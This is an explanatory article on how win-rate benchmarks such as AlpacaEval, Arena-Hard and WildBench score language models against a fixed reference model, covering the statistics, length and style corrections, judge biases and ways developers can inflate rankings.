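# Win-rate benchmarks against a fixed reference model, and how training can inflate their rankings

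## What a win rate against a reference model measures

A win-rate benchmark scores a language model by comparing its answers with those of a reference model, which is the same for every model tested. For each prompt, a judge reads one answer from each model and picks the better one. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's answer. Researchers built such benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, for requests that have no answer key, such as drafting an email or explaining a theorem to a child. Developers quote the scores when they release models, and some also train models in ways that raise the scores.

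A win rate depends on a set of prompts, the model being scored (the test model), the fixed model it is compared against (the reference model), a judge, and a rule for combining the judge's verdicts into one number. Researchers also call the reference model the "anchor" or the "baseline". The judge can be a person, but in current benchmarks it is usually another language model, which receives the prompt with both answers and returns a verdict. A language model may favor an answer merely because of its position, so the software typically shuffles the order of the answers.

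### The formula, and an example with 500 prompts

Let N be the number of prompts, and let vᵢ be the verdict on prompt i: 1 if the judge prefers the test model's answer, 0 if it prefers the reference model's, and ½ for a tie. The win rate W is the average verdict:

W = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. Its judges choose among five grades, from a clear loss to a clear win, but the average counts a narrow win the same as a clear one.

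The standard error estimates how far W would typically move if someone drew a fresh set of prompts from the same source:

SE = √[ Σ(vᵢ − W)² / (N − 1) ] / √N

Suppose that on 500 prompts the test model wins 260, ties 60 and loses 180. Then W = (260 + 30)/500 = 58%. The squared deviations add up to 106.8, which gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 54% to 62%. Other mixtures of verdicts produce the same win rate:

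| Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 60 | 180 | 58% | 2.1 points |
| 290 | 0 | 210 | 58% | 2.2 points |
| 80 | 420 | 0 | 58% | 0.8 points |

The models in the middle and bottom rows both score 58%, so a reader who sees only that number cannot tell them apart. The middle one loses to the reference two times in five, while the bottom one never loses and is nearly always indistinguishable from the reference.

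In a sample leaderboard from the *AlpacaEval* documentation, Guanaco-65B has a win rate of 71.8% and Vicuna-13B has one of 70.4%, each with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the table gives little reason to rank one above the other. A proper test would take the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt, since both answered the same prompts. The reference model has a win rate of exactly 50% and a standard error of zero, because a model compared with its own answers ties every time.

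The standard error reflects only the random choice of prompts. If the judge favors long answers, or the reference model is poor at one kind of task, adding more prompts will not remove the resulting error from W.

A win rate reflects only which answer the judge preferred, even if both were wrong or both were excellent. A 58% win rate is therefore different from 58% on an exam with known answers, which measures how often the model was right. Replacing the reference model with a weaker one will normally raise W, even though the test model is unchanged.

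### Early comparisons, and scores out of ten

The practice is older than today's chatbots. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked paid labelers whether they preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%. The reference was the set of human summaries rather than a model, and both percentages are win rates against those summaries. The models trained on human comparisons also wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length cut their preference rate by about 5 points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter version still won roughly 65% of the time.

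Three years later a language model took over as judge. For LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced an open chatbot built by university researchers, the developers put 80 questions to Vicuna and ChatGPT and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of the questions. That figure counts ties as wins, so counting them as half-wins would give the same win rate or a lower one. GPT-4 also marked every answer out of ten, and Vicuna's total of 638 was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement's title puts Vicuna at 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk leading to the developers' description of the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

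Both figures come from the same answers. Vicuna often lost to ChatGPT, but not by much, averaging 8.0 out of ten against ChatGPT's 8.7. A win rate counts only how often one answer is better, while a total score also reflects the size of the difference.

Even when a judge marks each answer out of ten, the mark can depend on the other answer it reads. In the Vicuna data, Vicuna's total was 694 when GPT-4 read its answers next to those of LLaMA-13B, a weaker model, and 638 when it read them next to ChatGPT's. Grading one answer at a time avoids this and is easier to do at scale. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that such grades may separate close models less well and are less stable when the judge or its instructions change.

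Also in 2023, *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues, assembled the parts in roughly their present form: 805 fixed instructions, 13 simulated annotators made by prompting language models in different ways, and OpenAI's Davinci003 as the reference model. The team chose Davinci003 because it was well studied and performed about as well as the models they were training. They wanted to make research on training methods cheap, so the win rate was a development tool from the start. The same 13 annotators supplied both the training feedback and the test verdicts, with noise deliberately added only during training. This could easily reward models only for pleasing the annotators, so the team also trained and scored models with human feedback. The two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.98.

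### Why use a single reference model?

Benchmarks use a single reference model mostly because it requires fewer pairings. Comparing every pair of M models takes M(M − 1)/2 pairings, which is 231 for 22 models. If one of the 22 serves as the reference, 21 pairings are enough. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts, which required 173,250 verdicts from each judge. A single reference would have required 15,750.

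Dubois and colleagues paid crowd-workers $242 to compare one model with the reference on their 805 instructions. At that price, comparing 22 models in all 231 pairings would cost about $56,000, while comparing 21 of them with the 22nd as a fixed reference would cost about $5,100. Language-model judges are much cheaper (the *AlpacaEval* documentation puts one evaluation at under $10 and three minutes), but the number of all-pairs comparisons still grows with the square of the number of models. Adding a 23rd model takes 22 new pairings in an all-pairs comparison and one against a fixed reference. For very short lists, a fixed reference may save nothing, since three models need three pairings among themselves and also three against an outside reference.

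The other advantage is that a model's score does not depend on which other models are on the list. Some leaderboards instead report the average win rate over many opponents, which does depend on them. If model B wins on 40% of prompts against A and 70% against C, its average is (40 + 70)/2 = 55%. Adding a fourth model that is exactly as good as C raises B's average to (40 + 70 + 70)/3 = 60%, even though B has not changed. B's score against a fixed reference would stay the same. The drawback of a fixed reference is that every score on the leaderboard depends on one model's answers.

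### From win rates to strengths

The 78% in that example follows from the other two percentages under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of turning pairwise results into a ranking. It gives each model i a single number, its strength sᵢ, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Only the difference between two strengths matters, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 2.33. Under the formula, these odds multiply, so A beats C at odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time. A's strength is 0.41 above B's and B's is 0.85 above C's, so A's is 1.25 above C's when the differences are added before rounding.

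The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than transitive preferences. Transitivity requires only that if the judge tends to prefer A to B and B to C, it also tends to prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry uses the first two win rates to fix the exact percentage of the time that the judge prefers A to C. Real verdicts may not match that percentage, and judges sometimes violate even transitivity.

When all the data are comparisons with one reference model whose strength is set to zero, a test model's Bradley–Terry strength is ln(W/(1 − W)), where W is its win rate. A win rate of 58% gives a strength of 0.32. A higher win rate always means a higher strength, so both measures rank models in the same order. Bradley–Terry also predicts the results of matches that nobody has run. For instance, Dubois and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's win rate against Davinci003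 from 44% to 55%. If Bradley–Terry holds, the trained model should beat the model it started from on about 61% of prompts.

The two win rates alone cannot test that prediction. With a single reference, the Bradley–Terry model has one adjustable strength for each observed win rate, so it always fits perfectly, even when it is badly wrong. Only direct matches between test models could reveal the error, and the design omits them to save money.

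### Checking the ranking against human votes

To check whether a benchmark's ranking matches what people prefer, researchers usually compare it with Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a UC Berkeley research project in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site collects votes instead of grades because it is hard to get a large crowd to grade by the same standard. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. The total had passed 10 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

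Arena has no reference model. It draws pairs from the whole pool of models and fits Bradley–Terry strengths to all the votes together. At first it used Elo, the chess system that updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site switched because most models do not change between votes, so the order of the votes should not matter, and because Bradley–Terry gave steadier ratings and better confidence intervals. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as in the win-rate formula.

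The usual statistic for comparing two rankings is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the same one on top:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If one ranking is A, B, C, D and the other is A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on three quarters of the pairs. A disagreement over two nearly equal models lowers tau as much as one over models that are far apart.

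That matters at the top of the current Arena table, where the gaps are small. In the table for 16 to 22 November 2026, as summarized in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the leader has 1527 points and the 29th model has 1482. Arena rates models on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. The models ranked seventh to tenth are within two points of each other, so an automatic benchmark that orders those four differently is not meaningfully wrong.

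Arena has other limits. It measures what its visitors like on the prompts they choose to type, which is not the same as correctness. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast before the models' names appear count toward the rankings, which guards against brand loyalty. It also says that companies test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and that a model joins the public table only if its maker decides to release it and it meets the site's policy. A published score may therefore belong to the best of several attempts. Constantin reports that the business that runs the table now earns its revenue from evaluation services for model labs and other companies, though nothing in the report suggests that payment affects rankings.

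Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared language-model judges' all-pairs rankings with Arena's human ranking and found a tau between 0.33 and 0.51, depending on which of five judges they used. Judges and voters thus agreed on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the pairs. The all-pairs rankings used no reference model, so a badly chosen reference cannot explain the disagreements. More likely causes are the judges' preferences, a prompt set that leans toward hard technical questions, and noise among nearly equal models. The *AlpacaEval* documentation reports a much higher correlation with Arena, 0.98, but that figure is for a different set of models and uses Spearman's coefficient, which is based on differences in rank position and is usually higher than tau.

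## How AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench compute their scores

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all average a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers. They differ in how finely the judge grades, how many reference models they use, and how they correct for judges' preference for long answers. These choices can change the models' ranking even when their answers stay the same.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model | Judge | Verdict | Correction |
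|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | win or loss | none |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | probability from 0 to 1 | length |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | five grades, both orders | style (optional) |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | five grades, both orders | style |
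| WildBench | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-2-70B-chat | GPT-4 Turbo | five grades | length margin |

### AlpacaEval's verdicts

AlpacaEval adopted AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, which come from five public datasets, and its reference model, text-davinci-003. Its developers regenerated that model's answers without AlpacaFarm's limit of 300 tokens (word fragments). The *AlpacaEval* documentation warns that this change alone makes the two benchmarks' scores incomparable. The reference is a stored file of answers, so replacing it with new answers from the same model can change every score.

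In version 1, GPT-4 ranked each pair of answers. The software shuffled the answers using the prompt as the seed, so all test models appeared in the same position on any given prompt. The developers checked GPT-4 against crowd-workers on about 650 prompts, with four workers judging each pair. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the majority 62.2% of the time. Because the workers also tended to prefer longer answers, GPT-4's agreement with them could not show whether it relied too much on length.

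By January 2024, AlpacaEval's original reference model, text-davinci-003, had become easy to beat, and GPT-4 beat it on 95.3% of prompts. Version 2, released that month, made GPT-4 Turbo both the reference model and the judge. The judge now names the better answer with a single token, and the software records the probability that the judge gave to each of the two possible tokens. If the judge gives the test model's answer a probability of 80%, that prompt adds 0.8 to the total instead of 1.

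The resulting win rate is an average probability, so it can differ from the share of prompts the model wins. Suppose a judge gives a test model's answer a 55% probability of being better than the reference model's on 60 prompts and a 5% probability on the other 40. The test model wins on 60% of the prompts, but its win rate is 35%.

### When the judge is also the reference

Since GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model, it compares its own answers with those of every test model. If it favors its own answers by the same amount against every opponent, all the scores fall but the order stays the same. The order could change if it also favors answers that resemble its own, because some test models write more like GPT-4 Turbo than others do, most obviously those trained on its outputs.

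In a small test, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) kept GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model but varied the judge. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judged the same five models. Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 43.3% with itself as judge and 47.5% with Mistral Large as judge. Mistral Large's score rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge to 45.5% with itself as judge, but it also gave the other models higher scores than GPT-4 Turbo did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. This is mildly reassuring, but five models, most with well-separated scores, are a weak test of whether a judge's preferences could reorder models with close scores.

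### Length control, term by term

Long answers were the more urgent problem. AlpacaEval's developers therefore estimate a length-controlled win rate, meaning the win rate a test model would have if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit this equation to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers m's answer) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ · tanh((Lₘ − L_b)/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Here m is the test model, b the reference model and x the prompt, and logistic(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

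- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models. With this term alone, the equation would be the Bradley–Terry model.
- φₘ · tanh((Lₘ − L_b)/σ) is the effect of length. Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The coefficient φₘ is how strongly the verdicts on this test model follow length.
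- (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ allows for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the reference model. γₓ is the prompt's difficulty, and the factor in front is how much that difficulty affects this pair of models.

To get the adjusted score, the developers keep the fitted coefficients and set Lₘ equal to L_b. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term vanishes:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over prompts of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

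For example, the quality and difficulty terms for a prompt might add up to −0.4. If the test model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference model's and φₘ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the equation gives a 55% chance that the judge prefers the test model. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

The developers estimate the difficulties γₓ once, using all the models together, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each test model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change existing scores. The reference model still scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of W into 100 − W.

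The length correction created a new way to inflate scores. A developer could cut a model's worst answers to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φₘ lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

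### Asking models to be brief or wordy

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the scores with those from the standard prompt.

| Test model | Win rate: brief / standard / wordy | Highest minus lowest | Length-controlled: brief / standard / wordy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 | 9.7 |
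| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 | 12.2 |

Depending on one sentence added to the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the length adjustment, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment worked best for Mixtral, removing almost all of the effect. For Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, the range shrank by only two or three points, though it is smaller relative to their higher adjusted scores. Some of the remaining effect may reflect real differences in quality, because a very short answer can leave out something the user needed. The regression cannot separate this from a judge's dislike of short answers.

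Length control also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the reference model's, rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell eight. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with developers of open models tuning them to AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers, although the shift alone cannot prove it.

### Arena-Hard: five grades and two orders

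Many of AlpacaEval's prompts are too easy to separate strong models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, whose prompts were selected from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. The team removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

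The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then looks for mistakes in the two answers it is comparing, A and B. It then gives one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. It does this twice for each prompt, with the answers in opposite orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per test model. If the judge favors the first answer, that helps the test model in one order and hurts it in the other, so most of the effect cancels.

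Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, describes how the benchmark's software turns these verdicts into a score. A slight preference counts as one win, a significant preference counts as three, and a tie counts as half a win. The weights can reverse an order, as in this invented example:

| Test model | Significant wins | Slight wins | Slight losses | Significant losses | Plain win rate | Weighted win rate |
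|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 60% | 43% |
| B | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 58% |

Model A wins more often, but 200 of its 1,000 verdicts are heavy losses, each counted three times. Its weighted win rate is therefore 600/(600 + 200 + 600), or 43%. Whether A or B should rank higher depends on how much a user minds an occasional very bad answer. A reader who sees only the published percentage may mistake it for the plain share of wins.

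The choice also affects how far apart models look. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, an archive of the version 0.1 verdicts, gives the grades equally spaced scores from 0 to 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) averages 0.67, while its published Arena-Hard score was 79.3%.

### Why the Bradley–Terry fit leaves the order alone

Arena-Hard's developers pass the results through a Bradley–Terry fit, as Chatbot Arena does. With one reference model and plain wins and losses, this step only turns each win rate W into the strength ln(W/(1 − W)), the formula from the previous section, and leaves the order alone. To see why, suppose test model m has w wins and l losses, and the reference model's strength is zero. The fit looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. The only part of the log-likelihood that contains sₘ is

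w · ln p + l · ln(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−sₘ))

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to sₘ is w(1 − p) − l·p, which is zero when p = w/(w + l). The fitted probability of beating the reference model therefore equals the observed win rate. Other models' results don't affect it, because each test model is compared only with the reference model.

Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4% on version 0.1, which corresponds to a strength of 0.42, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 41.5%, or −0.34. Converting these strengths back into win rates against the reference gives the same percentages. Ties and triple weights change w and l before the fit, but the same argument applies to the weighted totals. In the invented example, the weights reversed the order of A and B, and a Bradley–Terry fit would have preserved the reversal. The fit makes a difference on Chatbot Arena because models there face many different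 opponents.

Li and colleagues compute error bars with the bootstrap. The software draws a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes every score. After 100 rounds, the middle 95% of a model's scores form its interval. Claude 3 Opus's interval ran from 57.9% to 62.9%. Among 20 leading models, 87.4% of pairs had intervals that did not overlap, compared with 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older set of 80 two-turn questions. Clear separation is useful, but it does not mean the order is right, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also separate many models clearly.

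### Style control

Arena-Hard's counterpart to length control covers formatting as well. Li and colleagues add four style features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens, and the density of headings, bold text and lists. The equation becomes

P(i beats j) = logistic[ sᵢ − sⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ]

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by their sum and then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula, which uses the absolute difference, would treat the two gaps as equal. The style-controlled score uses only the strengths s, as if both answers had the same style.

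AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each test model, whereas Arena-Hard shares its four γ coefficients across all models. Because of this sharing, the equivalence with win rates no longer holds, and style control can change the order of the models. A model's score can also shift when the set of other models changes, which a fixed reference otherwise prevents.

Li and colleagues tested style control by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different instructions about style. Asking for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control. Asking for as much formatting as possible barely changed the score without style control (44.9), but lowered it to 34.9 with style control. Style control therefore removed the reward for padding, but it may have overcorrected for formatting, unless heavy formatting really did make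 the answers worse.

### Version 2, and judging the same answers twice

Version 2 of Arena-Hard appeared in spring 2025, when the developers added its verdicts to LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, the benchmark's public results browser. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists its reference models as o3-mini (January 2025 release) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 500 hard prompts cover only coding (253) and mathematics (247), by Yorke's count. Another 250 prompts ask for creative writing. The official setup uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge with style control, and GPT-4.1 is an alternative.

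To test how repeatable the scores are, Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini answers to the hard prompts three times, with identical instructions and the temperature set to zero. On a scale that spaces the five grades evenly, the scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Yet between any two runs, about 21% of prompts switched between win, tie and loss. The changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out.

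When models have similar scores, a one-point change can alter their ranks. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring, the three runs put GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Changing the scoring rule can matter more than rerunning the benchmark. An earlier run, scored with the official weights and style control, gave GPT-4.1 mini 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%. That score makes it look slightly worse than the reference model, although it looks slightly better on the other scale.

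### WildBench: three references and a graded reward

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) aims for prompts closer to ordinary use. Its 1,024 tasks come from a million logged conversations between chatbots and real users, after removal of tasks that three language models all rated as easy. The tasks keep up to four earlier turns, so the average input is about 3,400 characters, compared with 406 for Arena-Hard and 165 for AlpacaEval. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay reaches the length the user asked for. Two language models drafted the checklists, and people reviewed them. The judge works through a task's checklist before comparing the answers.

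The pairwise score, WB-Reward, gives a test model +1 when its answer is much better than the reference model's, +0.5 when it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 when it is slightly worse and −1 when it is much worse. The average, multiplied by 100, runs from −100 to 100. A score of 0 means the two models are level, as does a win rate of 50%. If every verdict were "much better" or "much worse", a win rate of 60% would correspond to a reward of 20.

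WildBench repeats this against three reference models and averages the results. These are some of the scores from 2024:

| Test model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama-2-70B-chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 45.3 | 58.4 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −46.9 | 0 | 21.4 | −8.5 |

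Claude 3 Opus is ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct when Claude 3 Haiku is the reference, but behind it when either of the other two models is. On average across the three references, Llama-3-70B-Instruct is ahead by less than a point. Averaging resolves such disagreements by giving each reference model equal weight, which is a convention.

WildBench's correction for length is simpler than a regression. It records a tie when an answer wins only slightly and is more than K characters longer than the other answer. An answer that is much better keeps its full point regardless of length. Lin and colleagues tried several values and found that K = 500 agreed best with human rankings. Leaderboard users can choose their own K, so the same verdicts can produce different rankings.

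WildBench also has a score, WB-Score, that doesn't use a reference model. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the software subtracts 5 and doubles the result. Scoring a model this way costs about $5, and the pairwise version costs three to four times as much.

### What the developers claimed about agreement with Arena

All three teams measured how well their rankings matched Chatbot Arena's in the first half of 2024. The figures below are the Spearman correlations each team calculated.

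| Who calculated it | Models | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v0.1 | WildBench (WB-Reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.919 | 0.932 | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 14 | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 |

Each benchmark does best in its own developers' comparison. The teams used different models and different versions of the Arena ranking, so this need not reflect bad faith. Lin and colleagues, for instance, used Arena's ratings for hard English prompts, which resemble WildBench's tasks. With 14 models, a few swaps between models adjacent in the ranking account for the whole difference between 0.965 and 0.978. In the same data, WildBench's average over three references did no better than Claude 3 Haiku as the only reference, at 0.982.

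The evidence that length control improves agreement with people is also mixed. Dubois and colleagues found that it raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, but on Lin and colleagues' 14 models it lowered the correlation from 0.960 to 0.924. The test with brief and wordy answers is therefore stronger evidence for length control than these correlations.

Arena-Hard's best-known figure is a 98.6% correlation with the Arena ranking, which Li and colleagues obtained by applying style control to both Arena-Hard and the human votes. Against the ordinary Arena ranking, the correlation was 93.2% and Kendall's tau was 0.80. All these figures are for models from early 2024 that often differed widely in ability. When Lushtaku and colleagues tested newer judges on 20 strong models of similar ability, most correlations were between 0.67 and 0.78, with wide error bars.

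### How people use the three benchmarks in late 2026

AlpacaEval's leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu, so it contains none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The top score, a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, belongs to a "null model" that its makers submitted to show that the benchmark could be gamed. A system built on the small open model Gemma-2-9B ranks below it with 78.5%. GPT-4o scored only 57.5% in July 2024, though few people would consider the Gemma system the better assistant.

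The software is still in use. Its developers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but scores from that judge do not belong on the old leaderboard. EvalScope, a general evaluation toolkit, includes an *alpaca_eval* benchmark that runs the 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and reference. It reports only the raw win rate, so a paper that takes its AlpacaEval score from this toolkit is using the version most sensitive to length. Lushtaku and colleagues also note that companies can update or retire the closed models that serve as judges, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores.

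Arena-Hard is more active. The aggregator LLM Stats lists 16 models in its *Arena-Hard v2* table, with an average score of 66.1%. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash leads with 86.2%. LLM Stats attributes the 98.6% agreement figure to version 2, but Li and colleagues measured it on version 0.1. Scores from different model announcements may not be comparable, because the software supports two judges. Researchers also use parts of the benchmark separately. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of models trained to judge answers, reprints Arena-Hard's judge instructions word for word.

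WildBench's developers planned regular updates, but version 2, from May 2024, was still the version in use in October 2026. That month, *RSI Arena* (2026) used it and Arena-Hard v2 to score a base model, ten models trained by AI agents, and an instruction-tuned model from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's model scored −3.7 on WildBench and 12.0 on Arena-Hard. The ten agent-trained models scored from −28.7 to −7.4 on WildBench and from 1.9 to 11.2 on Arena-Hard, where six of them scored between 3.3 and 4.9.

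## Why a much stronger or weaker reference hides differences between models

If a reference model beats two test models on every prompt, both score 0%, even when one is far better than the other. Likewise, both score 100% if they beat the reference on every prompt. Real scores rarely reach these limits, but scores near them also hide differences. For example, six RSI Arena models scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other on Arena-Hard, from 3.3% to 4.9%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in strength across that range is about the same as between a model at 50% and one at 60%.

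### One pair of models, several references

Suppose model A's strength is 0.4 higher than model B's, so that A would win 59.9% of direct comparisons, and the benchmark has 500 prompts. If the reference model is exactly as strong as B, B scores 50% and A scores 59.9%, each with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two errors are independent, the 9.9-point gap has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it is a little over three standard errors wide. B would outscore A in less than one in 1,000 random selections of prompts.

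If the reference model is 3 units stronger than B, B's odds of winning a prompt fall to about 1 to 20, and it scores 4.7% while A scores 6.9%. The standard error of each score shrinks to about 1 point, but the gap between the scores shrinks more, to 2.2 points. The gap has a standard error of 1.5 points, so it is now about one and a half standard errors wide, and B would finish ahead of A in about 7% of tries.

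| Reference's strength minus B's | A's score | B's score | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.6 | 95.3% | 93.1% | 2.2 points | 1.5 |
| 0 | 59.9% | 50.0% | 9.9 points | 3.2 |
| 1 | 35.4% | 26.9% | 8.5 points | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16.8% | 11.9% | 4.9 points | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6.9% | 4.7% | 2.2 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0.9 points | 0.9 |

A reference that is too weak hides the difference between models as much as one that is too strong. When the reference is 3 units weaker than A (2.6 weaker than B), both models score above 90%, and the gap between their win rates is again 2.2 points. Smaller mismatches hide little of the difference. Against a reference one unit stronger than B, B wins only 27% of prompts, but the gap is still 2.9 standard errors.

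A difference of 3 units is large but realistic. GPT-4's win rate of 95.3% against text-davinci-003, the first AlpacaEval reference, puts it 3.0 units above that model.

Even a well-matched reference gives a less precise comparison than judging the two models directly on the same number of prompts. If the judge compared A with B directly on the same 500 prompts, A's 59.9% win rate would be about 4.5 standard errors above an even split. Reaching the same certainty through a third model as strong as B takes twice as many prompts and two verdicts per prompt, or four times as many verdicts in total.

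### Information per prompt

The gap between models' win rates shrinks faster than the noise because of the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Let p be a test model's chance of beating the reference on a prompt. A small increase d in the model's strength raises its win rate by about p(1 − p) · d, while the standard error of the win rate over N prompts is √[p(1 − p)/N]. When the win rate falls from 50% to 4.7%, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.045. The effect of a small difference in strength therefore falls to 18% of its former size, but the standard error, which depends on the square root of p(1 − p), falls only to 43%.

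The same quantity appears in the Bradley–Terry fit. The previous section gave the slope of the log-likelihood as w(1 − p) − l·p, for a model with w wins and l losses. With N = w + l, that equals w − Np. Differentiating once more with respect to the strength gives

−N · p(1 − p)

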